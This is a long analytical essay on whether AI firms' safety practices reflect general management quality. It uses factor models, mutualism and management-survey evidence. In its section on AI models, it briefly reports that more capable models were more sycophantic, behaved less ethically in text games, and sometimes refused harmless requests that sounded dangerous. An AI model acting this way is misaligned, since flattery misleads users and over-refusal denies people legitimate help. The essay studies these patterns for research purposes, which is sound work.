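# Is a firm's AI safety capability mostly general organizational competence?

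## The question and what would count as an answer

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence try to keep it from doing harm by testing systems before release, monitoring how customers use them, planning for accidents and protecting employees who report dangers. Some companies do far more of this than others, and those that do well on one step tend to do well on the rest. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three highest grades in all six areas of safety, and the same three led the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

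Companies with good AI safety practices may be careful about AI in particular, or they may simply be well run and do most things well, including safety. General management quality means how well an organization sets targets, monitors work, fixes problems and handles people, whatever it produces. On the one-factor view, differences between firms in their safety practices mostly reflect that general quality. On the separable view, they mostly reflect distinct decisions to commit money, staff and authority to safety, and a firm could make some of those decisions without the others.

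Neither view is plausible in its pure form. A chaotic company will not run a careful testing program however much its founders want one, and a well-managed company will not run a test that nobody in charge has asked for. So the dispute is about how much of a firm's safety capability comes from general competence, and the answer matters for policy. If nearly all of it does, a regulator can learn a lot about a firm from a few checks, and help with ordinary management might count as safety policy. If safety practices are separate from one another, someone has to check each one and probably require it too.

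### Safety controls, and two kinds of firm

A safety control is a specific practice meant to prevent or limit harm from AI. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures of this general kind from 13 published frameworks and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups. Six of those groups give the flavor:

- testing and auditing, in which staff or outsiders look for dangerous behavior in a system, often before release;
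- staged deployment, where a firm gives a system to a few users first and checks that it is safe before letting in more;
- post-deployment monitoring for misuse and for harmful effects that the tests missed;
- incident response, the plans and tools for containing harm once something has gone wrong;
- whistleblower protection, which lets employees report a danger in confidence without losing their jobs;
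- security for the model itself, so that nobody steals or tampers with it.

Saeri and colleagues count something as a mitigation if it reduces a risk. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, use a looser definition, under which a practice need only be *intended* to reduce risk. The looser definition is better here because whether a control works should be an empirical question, not part of the definition. It also fits how people compile lists of such practices. Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 practices that AI laboratories might adopt, and all but one had majority support. The survey is good evidence of what informed people want laboratories to do, but much weaker evidence of which practices prevent harm.

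The controls differ in how much they resemble ordinary business. A firm that has already planned for a data breach or a factory fire knows roughly what an incident plan looks like. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes rare expertise that good general management doesn't supply. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) similarly divide the evidence a developer could give a regulator into technical evidence about the model and operational evidence about the organization, including its information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. The one-factor view looks more promising from the start for the operational part, so it could turn out to be right about incident plans but wrong about weapons tests.

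Perhaps a dozen companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Far more firms only use AI, such as a bank that buys access to a chatbot or a retailer that installs software to screen job applicants. "Control" means different activities for these two groups, and researchers have had to study them by different methods.

Most of the evidence on frontier developers comes from experts reading documents. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies mainly from public information, could not independently check their claims, and acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies only on their published policies for managing catastrophic risk. This work is impressively detailed, but with only nine or twelve firms, one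 unusual company can shift a correlation a long way.

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to study firms that use AI. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) reports a survey of 1,000 organizations, with separate scores for company-wide arrangements and for what the organizations do with particular systems. In a survey of business leaders reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), organizations averaged 2.3 on a four-point scale of maturity in responsible AI. At level 2 a firm is still working its practices into the organization, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. The samples are large enough for statistics, but respondents are usually rating their own employers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews about five years of research and finds results dispersed across studies of different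 roles and organizations. A finding about banks that use chatbots may not apply to the companies that train the chatbots.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that AI safety is "really just" good management, they may have any of three claims in mind.

The statistical claim is that safety controls correlate strongly across firms. Two measures correlate when firms that score high on one tend to score high on the other. The usual scale runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is no such tendency and 1 means the two scores rise together in perfect proportion.

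The causal claim is that improving a firm's general management, with everything else unchanged, would improve its safety controls.

The practical claim is that improving management would improve safety as much as targeted measures do, such as requiring testing or funding a safety team. This is the claim a government or funder needs to evaluate, and it requires the most evidence because it compares the sizes of two effects.

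An invented example of 200 software firms shows how far apart these can be. 100 of the firms sell AI tools to hospitals and 100 make video games, and which market a firm entered depended on where its founders used to work. Hospitals require pre-release testing and an incident plan in their contracts but enforce them imperfectly, so 90 of the hospital suppliers do the testing and 90 have the plan. Among the game makers, 10 do the testing and 10 have the plan. Hospitals also push their suppliers to set monthly targets and appoint a quality manager, so 90 of the suppliers are well managed, compared with 10 of the game makers. Within each market, testing, having a plan and being well managed are independent of one another.

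Suppose an analyst who knows nothing about the contracts studies these firms. Of the 100 well-managed firms, 82 test before release (81 hospital suppliers and one game maker), compared with 18 of the 100 badly managed firms. The correlation between any two of management, testing and incident plans is 0.64. The statistical claim is true, and management looks very much like the cause of both testing and incident plans.

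Then she splits the firms by market. Among hospital suppliers, 90% of both the well-managed and the badly managed firms test before release. Among game makers, the figure is 10% for both. If she sent consultants to every badly managed game maker and they all became well managed, still only 10 game makers in 100 would test before release. The causal claim is false here, so the practical claim is too. A contract like the hospitals' would have raised the number to about 90.

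The practical claim can fail even if management is a cause of safety controls. Suppose the consultants raise the number of game makers that do testing from 10 to 15. Anyone who wants more testing should still prefer the contract, unless the consultants are very cheap.

In the example, the hospital contract is a confounder, a third variable that affects both the supposed cause (management) and the supposed effect (testing) and so distorts the link between them. An older definition included any variable that existed before the supposed cause and was associated with both it and the effect. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder* that this is too broad, because holding some such variables constant creates a distortion where there was none. They instead define a confounder as a member of a set of prior variables that removes the distortion when an analyst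 holds the whole set constant, but no longer does so if she drops any member.

Among real firms, size is an obvious possible common cause. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organizations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most of those with under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Large firms may also have more professional management. Size could therefore produce a correlation between general competence and safety capability even if neither influenced the other. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, holds firm size and industry constant when comparing workplace conditions with the practices that respondents adopt. This approach would reveal the influence of the hospital contracts, provided the industry codes separated hospital suppliers from game makers.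 It would not account for unrecorded causes, such as the founders' convictions.

The requirement that a confounder come before the supposed cause also matters in practice. Well-managed firms tend to grow, so comparing only firms of equal size can remove part of the effect of good management that the comparison is meant to measure.

### Doing things and preventing harm

So far "safety" has meant having the controls. But controls are meant to reduce harm, and a record of a firm's controls is a poor substitute for a record of harm. A process measure records what a firm does or promises, such as having a whistleblower policy or testing the model for three weeks. An outcome measure records the resulting harm or model behavior, such as how often the model helps a user who asks for something dangerous.

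The distinction comes from medicine, where the standard version has three parts. *Quality Indicators as Tools for Clinical Governance in Healthcare* describes them as structure (staff, equipment, policies), process (what clinicians do during care) and outcome (deaths, complications, how patients function afterwards). For AI companies it makes sense to merge structure with process, since outsiders mostly learn about both from the same documents.

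Evidence from medicine also suggests that what an organization has or does may be a poor guide to its results. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) used published measures from nearly 80 Dutch hospitals a year over 2011–2018, covering breast cancer, colorectal cancer and hip replacement. It made 204 comparisons between something a hospital had or did and a result for its patients. Only 27, or 13.2%, were statistically significant, and in 11 of those, better procedures went with worse results. Chance alone would have produced about ten significant results.

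Experiments on individual patients have shown that some of the procedures do work, including antibiotics given around the time of surgery. Salampessy and colleagues suggest several reasons why a procedure can help patients even though scores for following it don't identify the better hospitals. Some hospitals may inflate their scores. Many other things affect a patient's recovery. And a hospital with a high infection rate may react by following the antibiotic rules more strictly, so that bad results lead to good process scores. An AI company that hires a safety team after a scandal would show the same pattern.

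Even if management quality perfectly explained every safety control, it would remain open whether better-managed firms cause less harm. Most of the evidence on AI companies consists of process measures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reserves one of its six areas for demonstrated outcomes, but even that area includes watermarking and policies on military use, which are closer to company practices than to outcomes. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. In a survey that Stanford HAI reports, 8% of organizations said they had experienced an AI incident, but a well-run firm may report more incidents than a careless one because it notices more of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of AI developers ask whether a company's culture leads it to search for hidden faults before they cause an accident, as well as whether it has the right policies. That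 is still a process measure, but it is harder to satisfy with paperwork.

### What each view predicts

Positive correlations among safety controls are consistent with both views, so the pattern in the grades does not settle much. If the one-factor view is right, safety controls should also correlate with signs of good management unrelated to AI, such as whether the firm delivers on time or deals properly with employees who perform badly. And among firms of equal management quality, the correlations between controls should mostly disappear.

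On the separable view, controls that share a team or a budget should correlate, and others should not. The company that leads in testing might be mediocre at protecting whistleblowers. But a strong correlation across all the controls would not be enough to show general competence, because commitment to safety could also produce it. A company whose head cares a great deal about safety may choose every control on the list, while one whose head does not care may reject them all, even if the two are equally well managed. Telling commitment from competence therefore requires a measure of management taken separately from the safety grades.

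Change over time gives a better test. Management quality belongs to the whole organization and probably shifts slowly. On the one-factor view, controls should improve or decay together, and a company that overhauls its general management should get better even at controls that nobody was trying to improve. On the separable view, individual controls can change quickly as budgets change and particular people join or leave, and a company can drop one control while everything else keeps running smoothly. The second pattern looks like what the Future of Life Institute describes at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. That is hard to explain as a decline in management. But changes at several companies at once, in either direction, need careful interpretation, because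 competition or a new law can shift all their controls together without any change in management.

The most telling case is one where an outside authority requires a single control. On the one-factor view, controls go together because they all depend on how well the firm is managed. Forcing a firm to adopt one control does not make it better managed, so its other controls should stay the same. Every firm should have the required control, but it should work well only at the well-run ones. The badly run ones should produce a document that nobody follows. On the separable view, a badly run firm that puts enough money and authority behind the required control should get one that works. Its other controls might stay the same, or might get worse if the firm takes people away from them to comply.

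Something like this experiment is under way. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and when Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve that existed, the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. A company can evidently have a framework without having a good one. Defenders of the one-factor view will attribute the spread to management, while defenders of the separable view will attribute it to how much effort each company chose to put in. To decide between them, someone would have to find badly run companies that put in as much effort as well-run ones and check whether their frameworks were worse.

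## What it means for safety controls to share one factor

The one-factor view takes its structure from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single cause. As the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Spearman treated a student's grade in English as the sum of a general factor that affects every subject, a second factor that affects only English, and random variation from test to test. Psychologists call the general factor *g*. It is a latent factor, which means that researchers can't observe it directly and instead infer it from correlations among the things they can observe, such as grades. The one-factor view applies the same model to firms, with safety controls in place of school subjects and general management quality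 in place of *g*.

### The model and its arithmetic

Suppose someone has scored many firms on several safety controls. For firm *i* and control *j*, the model is

*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*F*ᵢ + *s*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *x* is the firm's score on the control, and *F* is the firm's value on the latent factor, which is the same for every control. The loading, *λ*, is the strength of the link between the control and the factor, and it is the same for every firm. The term *s* covers whatever the firm does unusually well or badly on this one control, perhaps because it hired an outstanding testing team, and *e* is noise, such as a rater's misreading of a policy. The model assumes that *F*, *s* and *e* are uncorrelated with one another, and that a firm's *s* and *e* for one control are uncorrelated with those for any other, so two controls are correlated only because both depend on *F*.

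The arithmetic is easiest if every score, and *F* itself, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.) The correlation between two controls is then the average, over all firms, of the product of their scores. Every term in that product that involves *s* or *e* averages to zero, which leaves *λ*ⱼ*λ*ₖ, the product of the two loadings. By the same reasoning, the factor accounts for *λ*² of a control's variance.

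If every loading is 0.8, any two controls correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The shared factor explains 64% of the variance of each control and leaves the other 36%, called specific variance, unexplained. The correlation matches the share of variance explained only because the loadings are equal. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.5, the correlation would be 0.45, and the factor would explain 81% of the variance of one control and 25% of the other.

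With a specific variance of 36%, scores on a control vary 60% as much among firms with the same value of *F* as they do among all firms, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. A firm one standard deviation above average on the factor is ahead of about 84% of firms, if scores follow a bell curve. Its expected score on each control is 0.8 standard deviations above average, but it has a 9% chance of being below average on any given one. Across six controls, it has a 44% chance of being below average on at least one. A regulator who knew *F* exactly but inspected nothing would not know which of these firms had a below-average control.

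Some of that 36% may be noise. A single score per control cannot show how much, but a second, independent scoring could. If the two scorings of a control correlated at 0.9, noise would make up 10% of the variance, and the remaining 26% would be real differences specific to that control, which are the only part that supports the separable view.

The model can be tested because it implies that controls are uncorrelated among firms with the same *F*. If testing and monitoring correlate at 0.75 when their loadings imply 0.64, something else links them, such as a shared team. Spearman's own theory failed this kind of test. Shalizi writes that when psychologists looked at larger and more varied sets of mental tests, they found correlations that the general factor could not explain.

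However, passing the test doesn't show what *F* is. In the invented example of 200 software firms, a one-factor model fits management, testing and incident plans perfectly, with loadings of 0.8. But the factor is the market the firm sells to, not how well it is managed. Being a hospital supplier correlates at exactly 0.8 with each of the three.

### Eigenvalues and the share of variance

Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across firms when the squared weights must add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue. Each standardized control has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of controls, and a component's share of the total variance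 is its eigenvalue divided by that number.

If every pair of six controls correlates at 0.64, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (5 × 0.64) = 4.2 and the other five are 0.36 each. The first component then explains 4.2/6, or 70%, of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a higher share for the scores of 19 AI models on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of 5, or 90%, and the second was 0.35.

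The 70% is higher than the factor model's 64% because a component also includes the parts specific to each score and their noise. For this reason, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, prefers factor models for studying what measures have in common.

Researchers often decide how many factors to keep with parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all those from random data of the same size. Zhu's data on 96 versions of AI models and 12 benchmarks had a first eigenvalue of 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79. With only nine companies, the threshold would be much higher, because small random samples produce large eigenvalues by chance.

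Even a first factor that passes easily is weak evidence of a common cause. If a set of measures all correlate positively, they must mathematically have a general factor on which they all load positively. The share of variance it explains can also look large when the correlations are modest. If six controls all correlate with each other at only 0.3, the first component explains 42% of the variance. Shalizi randomly generated positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average, though no common cause had produced the correlations.

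A dominant factor may even be a result of the scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes a "reflective" latent variable, which causes people's test scores, from a "formative" one, which is a consequence of them. A company's overall safety grade is formative, since it goes up as a result of better testing.

### A general factor and a safety factor together

The bifactor model allows for two influences at once:

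*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*G*ᵢ + *γ*ⱼ*S*ᵢ + *s*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*G* is general management quality, which affects everything the firm does. *S* is a safety factor, such as commitment to safety, that affects only the safety controls. *G* and *S* are uncorrelated. A control's loading on *S* is *γ*. This is probably the most useful model for the dispute between the one-factor and separable views, because it reduces the question to the sizes of two sets of loadings.

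Suppose each safety control has a loading of 0.6 on *G* and 0.53 on *S*. Competence then accounts for 36% of its variance and commitment for 28%, a total of 64%. Any two safety controls still correlate at 0.64, as they did when *G* was the only shared factor, so distinguishing the two cases requires a separate measure of management.

If on-time delivery has a loading of 0.8 on *G*, it correlates with each safety control at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the one-factor case, but at only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in the bifactor case. Among firms with equal *G*, two safety controls are uncorrelated in the one-factor case but correlate at 0.44 in the bifactor case.

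Removing the first component to look for smaller factors can create negative correlations that don't reflect real trade-offs. When Krakauer removed it from models' scores on five benchmarks, he found two clusters: competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53. Most of the other pairs turned negative, and the average across all pairs was −0.24. He reads the negative correlations as specialization that the general factor had hidden. But his first component weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so what remained of each model's five scores had to add up to roughly zero. Five such remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average whatever the data, so only the pattern of clusters is informative. Subtracting a company's average grade from its grades in six areas of safety will likewise produce apparent trade-offs, with correlations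 averaging about −0.2, even if no company ever traded one area against another.

### Rival explanations of a general factor

Psychologists have argued for a century about what *g* is, and two of the alternatives to a single cause carry over well to firms.

Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that many small, independent causes can produce a general factor. On his account, the mind contains a huge number of elementary abilities, each test draws on many of them, and two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. He held that people differ in which of these abilities they have, with no general ability behind them.

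A firm's elementary abilities would be resources such as complete logs of model outputs, a lawyer who answers quickly, engineers who are free on weekends, or a manager with the power to delay a launch. Imagine 100 of these, all equally important, where having one makes a firm no more likely to have another. Each safety control draws on 64 of them, chosen at random. Two controls then share about 41, so their correlation is about 41/64, or 0.64. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.8 fits well, but calling the factor "management quality" only names how many of the resources a firm has. On this account, improving safety would mean supplying particular resources. Better logs, for example, would help every control that uses logs but no others.

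Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, list three objections that other psychologists have made to Thomson. Some very narrow mental tests have high loadings on *g*, though they should draw on few abilities. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while some closely related ones correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill, though Thomson's theory predicts broader harm. The second objection suggests a check for firms. If whistleblower protection and testing for biological weapons risks, which share few people or tools, correlate as strongly as testing and monitoring do, then shared resources are a poor explanation for the correlations.

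Van der Maas and colleagues' own theory is mutualism, in which abilities strengthen one another as they develop. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. They adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that help each other:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + (*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

This describes one person, where *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*. The first part is growth at speed *a*ᵢ toward a ceiling *K*ᵢ that depends on the person's biology. The second part adds growth due to the other abilities, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* raises ability *i*. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability levels off at its own ceiling plus a contribution from every other ability.

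They then simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the ceilings were unrelated and the abilities did not help one another, the correlations were close to zero and there was no general factor. When the ceilings shared a common influence, as *g* theory assumes, the correlations were about 0.5 and a one-factor model fit. In the third simulation, the ceilings were unrelated but every ability helped every other with a strength of 0.05. The correlations were again about 0.5 and a one-factor model fit. Some versions of mutualism, including this one, imply exactly the same correlations as the factor model, so a single round of testing cannot distinguish them.

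Mutualism is quite plausible for safety controls. An incident log improves testing because testers can turn each past incident into a new test. Better testing shows the monitoring team what to look for, and monitoring adds entries to the log. Suppose each firm has six controls, and each control settles at a level equal to the firm's direct investment in it plus 13.4% of the combined level of the other five. If firms' investments in the six controls are unrelated and vary equally, any two controls will correlate at 0.64.

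Suppose a regulator forces a firm to invest one more point in its incident log. Under mutualism, each of the other five controls improves by 0.36 points, and the log itself improves by 1.24 because those controls improve it in turn. On the one-factor view, the other controls should not change. On Thomson's account, they improve only if complying with the rule adds a resource that they also use. These theories fit the same correlations equally well, but they have different implications for whether to require a control. Mutualism is the most encouraging for a regulator, because under it a rule requiring one control also improves the other five.

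Measuring the same people twice can help separate the theories. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicted this, but the *g* theory did not. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that *g*, Thomson's theory and mutualism can also be true together. A well-run firm might have more of the shared resources and also be better at passing lessons from the incident log to the testers.

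### The precedent from AI models

Researchers have asked a similar question about AI models: do models that score well on safety tests have a separate safety property, or are they just more capable? *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

Researchers scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first principal component explained 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. They did not use the safety benchmarks to define the general factor, and a study of firms would also need to keep its safety measures out of the general factor.

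The results varied enormously. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models were safer by that benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
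| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
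| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.40 low. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The figure for biological weapons is expected, because that benchmark gives higher scores to models with less knowledge of the subject. The figures for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI are more interesting because the more capable models showed more knowledge of ethics but behaved worse.

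The choice of measure also mattered a great deal. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration correlated with accuracy at 0.96 when measured by the common Brier score, but at only 0.20 when measured by root mean square calibration error. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so it mostly measured accuracy. Measures of firms can have the same problem. The number of safety tests a company runs will tend to grow with the company, but the share of its releases that it tests need not.

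These correlations may not be effects of capability. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers had learned more about safety training by the time they built them. Benchmark scores could therefore correlate with capability because safety work improved over the same period. The negative correlations may not be permanent either, since the last figure in the table could change sign if developers start removing weapons knowledge from their best models. An analyst could also shift the results by choosing which models to include.

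Ren and colleagues partly answer this by also analyzing 27 base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants and so have had little safety training. TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 0.70 and MT-Bench at 0.64. Safety training therefore probably doesn't explain most of either correlation, though it may explain why both were higher in chat models. Ren and colleagues also advise developers to recheck safety benchmarks as training methods change. The equivalent problem is harder for firms. They may have become more competent and more committed to safety over the same years, and there is no equivalent of a base model that would let researchers study a firm's competence without that commitment.

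The 2024 figures describe models far weaker than today's, but newer studies still find a strong general factor in capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70% of the variance, though up to two more factors also passed parallel analysis.

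It is less certain what the factor represents. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that in ordinary factor models it is largely a proxy for the AI model's size. Zhu found that it tracks release date, and that adjusting for date cut the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero. Among firms, time could be a confounder in the same way as size.

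Zhu also shows why a dominant factor does not make separate scores redundant. Parallel analysis kept only one factor in his data. Yet when he hid one benchmark of professional or agentic work at a time and predicted it from the other 11, three factors explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for a single average. This modest advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Still, a safety scorecard with one dominant factor could contain useful information in its separate columns.

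Safety benchmarks look much less unified than capability benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of both kinds. Capability benchmarks agreed almost regardless of what they were supposed to test, while safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often disagreed. Models that were better at refusing dangerous requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that merely sounded dangerous. The main results held for models from both before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that one generation of safety training explains them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general gains in capability would predict.

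For AI models, the evidence favors something like the separable view, but it is only indirect evidence about firms. Benchmarks measure outcomes, and a well-run company could carry out every safety control and still sell a model that refuses too much.

Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether another AI model graded the answers. They found that sharing a grading method predicted agreement between two benchmarks, while sharing a subject did not. Expert grading of AI companies is also a shared method. If experts' general impression of a company influences every grade they give it (the halo effect), the grades will have a strong first factor even if the company's safety controls are largely unrelated.

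## How general management quality is measured

Over the past two decades, economists have built a measure of general management quality, mostly by phoning factories. The measure is independent of any safety grades.

### The World Management Survey

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, introduced the method now known as the World Management Survey. In the summer of 2004, their interviewers telephoned plant managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm on 18 practices, from 1 for the worst practice to 5 for the best:

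- three on operations, such as how the firm documents improvements to its processes;
- five on monitoring, including whether the firm tracks performance and acts on what it finds;
- five on targets, including whether they are realistic and easy to understand;
- five on incentives, including how the firm promotes people and what it does about those who perform badly.

A firm's overall score is the plain average of the 18, after a conversion that puts every practice on the same scale.

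People who know they are being rated tend to give the answer they think the interviewer wants, so the interviewers asked open questions, such as how the firm promotes its employees. They kept asking for examples until they could judge what the firm usually did. The managers did not know they were being scored. The interviewers knew the firm's name but nothing about its financial performance, and since the median firm had 675 employees, they had probably never heard of it.

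Hiding a firm's performance from the interviewers guards against the halo effect, which has misled many writers on management. *The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Enron, which business-school case studies praised for its talented staff and innovation until it collapsed in an accounting scandal.

Firms with higher management scores in the 2004 survey were more productive and more profitable, and they were less likely to go bankrupt in the following year. A firm at the 75th percentile for management was 3% to 8% more productive than one at the 25th, depending on what else the analysis held constant. For comparison, the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity was 32%.

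### How much of a score is noise

To see how reliable the scores were, Bloom and Van Reenen had a second interviewer call a different manager at 64 of the firms, usually at a different plant. The overall scores from the two interviews correlated at 0.734. The researchers estimated that noise made up 42% of the variation in scores on a single practice, but only 25% of the variation in firms' average scores, because averaging cancels some of the errors.

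It is a little surprising that so few of the errors in the 18 scores cancel out. If they were independent, averaging should have cut the noise to about 5%. The errors must therefore tend to go in the same direction within an interview, as they would if a proud manager described every practice too favorably. Real differences between the two plants would have the same effect. Either way, some of the correlation among the 18 practices comes from the particular manager or plant rather than the firm as a whole.

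When the survey team later repeated the exercise at 222 firms, the two scores correlated less well, at 0.51, so noise may account for nearly half of the variation in firms' averages. Most of the disagreement seems to arise because two managers at the same firm describe different things, not because of the scoring. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues report that a second person listened in on most of the interviews and scored them separately, and the two sets of scores for the same interviews correlated at 0.887. The noise in firms' averages makes it hard for a study of safety to hold management constant.

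### From 18 practices to all the others

Bloom and Van Reenen argue that the survey can measure a firm's management as a whole, even though it has no questions about strategy, such as how to set prices or whether to buy another company. Firms that do well on some of the 18 practices tend to do well on the others, and if the same is true of practices the survey left out, the 18 can stand in for them. In a factor analysis, every practice loaded heavily on one factor, which accounted for 48% of the variation. The next factor accounted for only 7% and separated firms that were relatively good at managing people from those relatively good at running the factory floor.

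The one-factor view of AI safety also depends on an inference from measured practices to unmeasured ones, but across a much wider gap, from targets and promotions to whistleblower protection and tests for biological weapons risks. Correlations among the 18 practices can't justify that inference, because they would be just as strong if a nineteenth practice had a loading of zero on the common factor, so the nineteenth practice has to be measured too.

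Bloom and colleagues report that firms with higher management scores also tend to have more family-friendly policies, use energy more efficiently, and do more research and patenting. This is some evidence for the one-factor view, because critics had suggested that efficient management might harm workers, the environment or creativity. But Bloom and colleagues concede that high scorers could still be systematically bad at something the survey leaves out.

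### One score for a whole firm?

The discussion so far has treated each firm as having a single level of management quality. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a much larger survey. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau, which sent manufacturing plants a questionnaire with 16 multiple-choice questions on monitoring, targets and incentives. One wave covered 2010 and the other covered 2015. The law required plants to reply, and each wave covered about 35,000 of them.

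The gap in management between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles accounted for about 22% of the corresponding gap in output per worker. Research and development spending also accounted for 22%, the share of employees with degrees for 16%, and information technology for 12%. These are statistical associations, so they don't show that better management would close a fifth of the gap.

The bureau mistakenly sent reminders to some plants that had already replied, and about 500 plants returned two questionnaires completed by different people. Bloom and colleagues used the differences between the two sets of answers to estimate that noise made up 45% of the variation in scores. They could then remove the noise and estimate how much of the remaining variation was between firms and how much was between plants of the same firm.

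About 58% of the variation in management quality across plants lay between firms and 42% within them, but the split depended heavily on firm size. The firm accounted for about 90% of the variation in firms with two plants, but only about 35% in firms with 150 or more plants. A single score for the whole firm therefore describes management well in firms with few plants but badly in the largest firms, where management quality at any two plants would have a correlation of only about 0.35.

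This doesn't favor the separable view, because all of a plant's safety controls might still share one factor, which is how well that plant is run. But a score for the whole company would then predict those controls poorly, and a regulator who relied on the company's general reputation could make serious mistakes about its individual plants.

Management quality varies within large firms partly because those firms do different things in different places. After Bloom and colleagues adjusted for industry and location, the share of variation found within firms fell from 42% to 19%. A single score may therefore describe a big company with one line of business better than it describes a conglomerate.

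The census survey also recorded a change in one part of management while the rest stayed the same. In 2012, Michigan and Indiana introduced right-to-work laws, which prohibit agreements that make workers join or pay a union. Unions often oppose tying pay and promotion to performance. Compared with plants in neighboring states, plants in Michigan and Indiana raised their incentive scores by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, while their scores on monitoring and targets did not change. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

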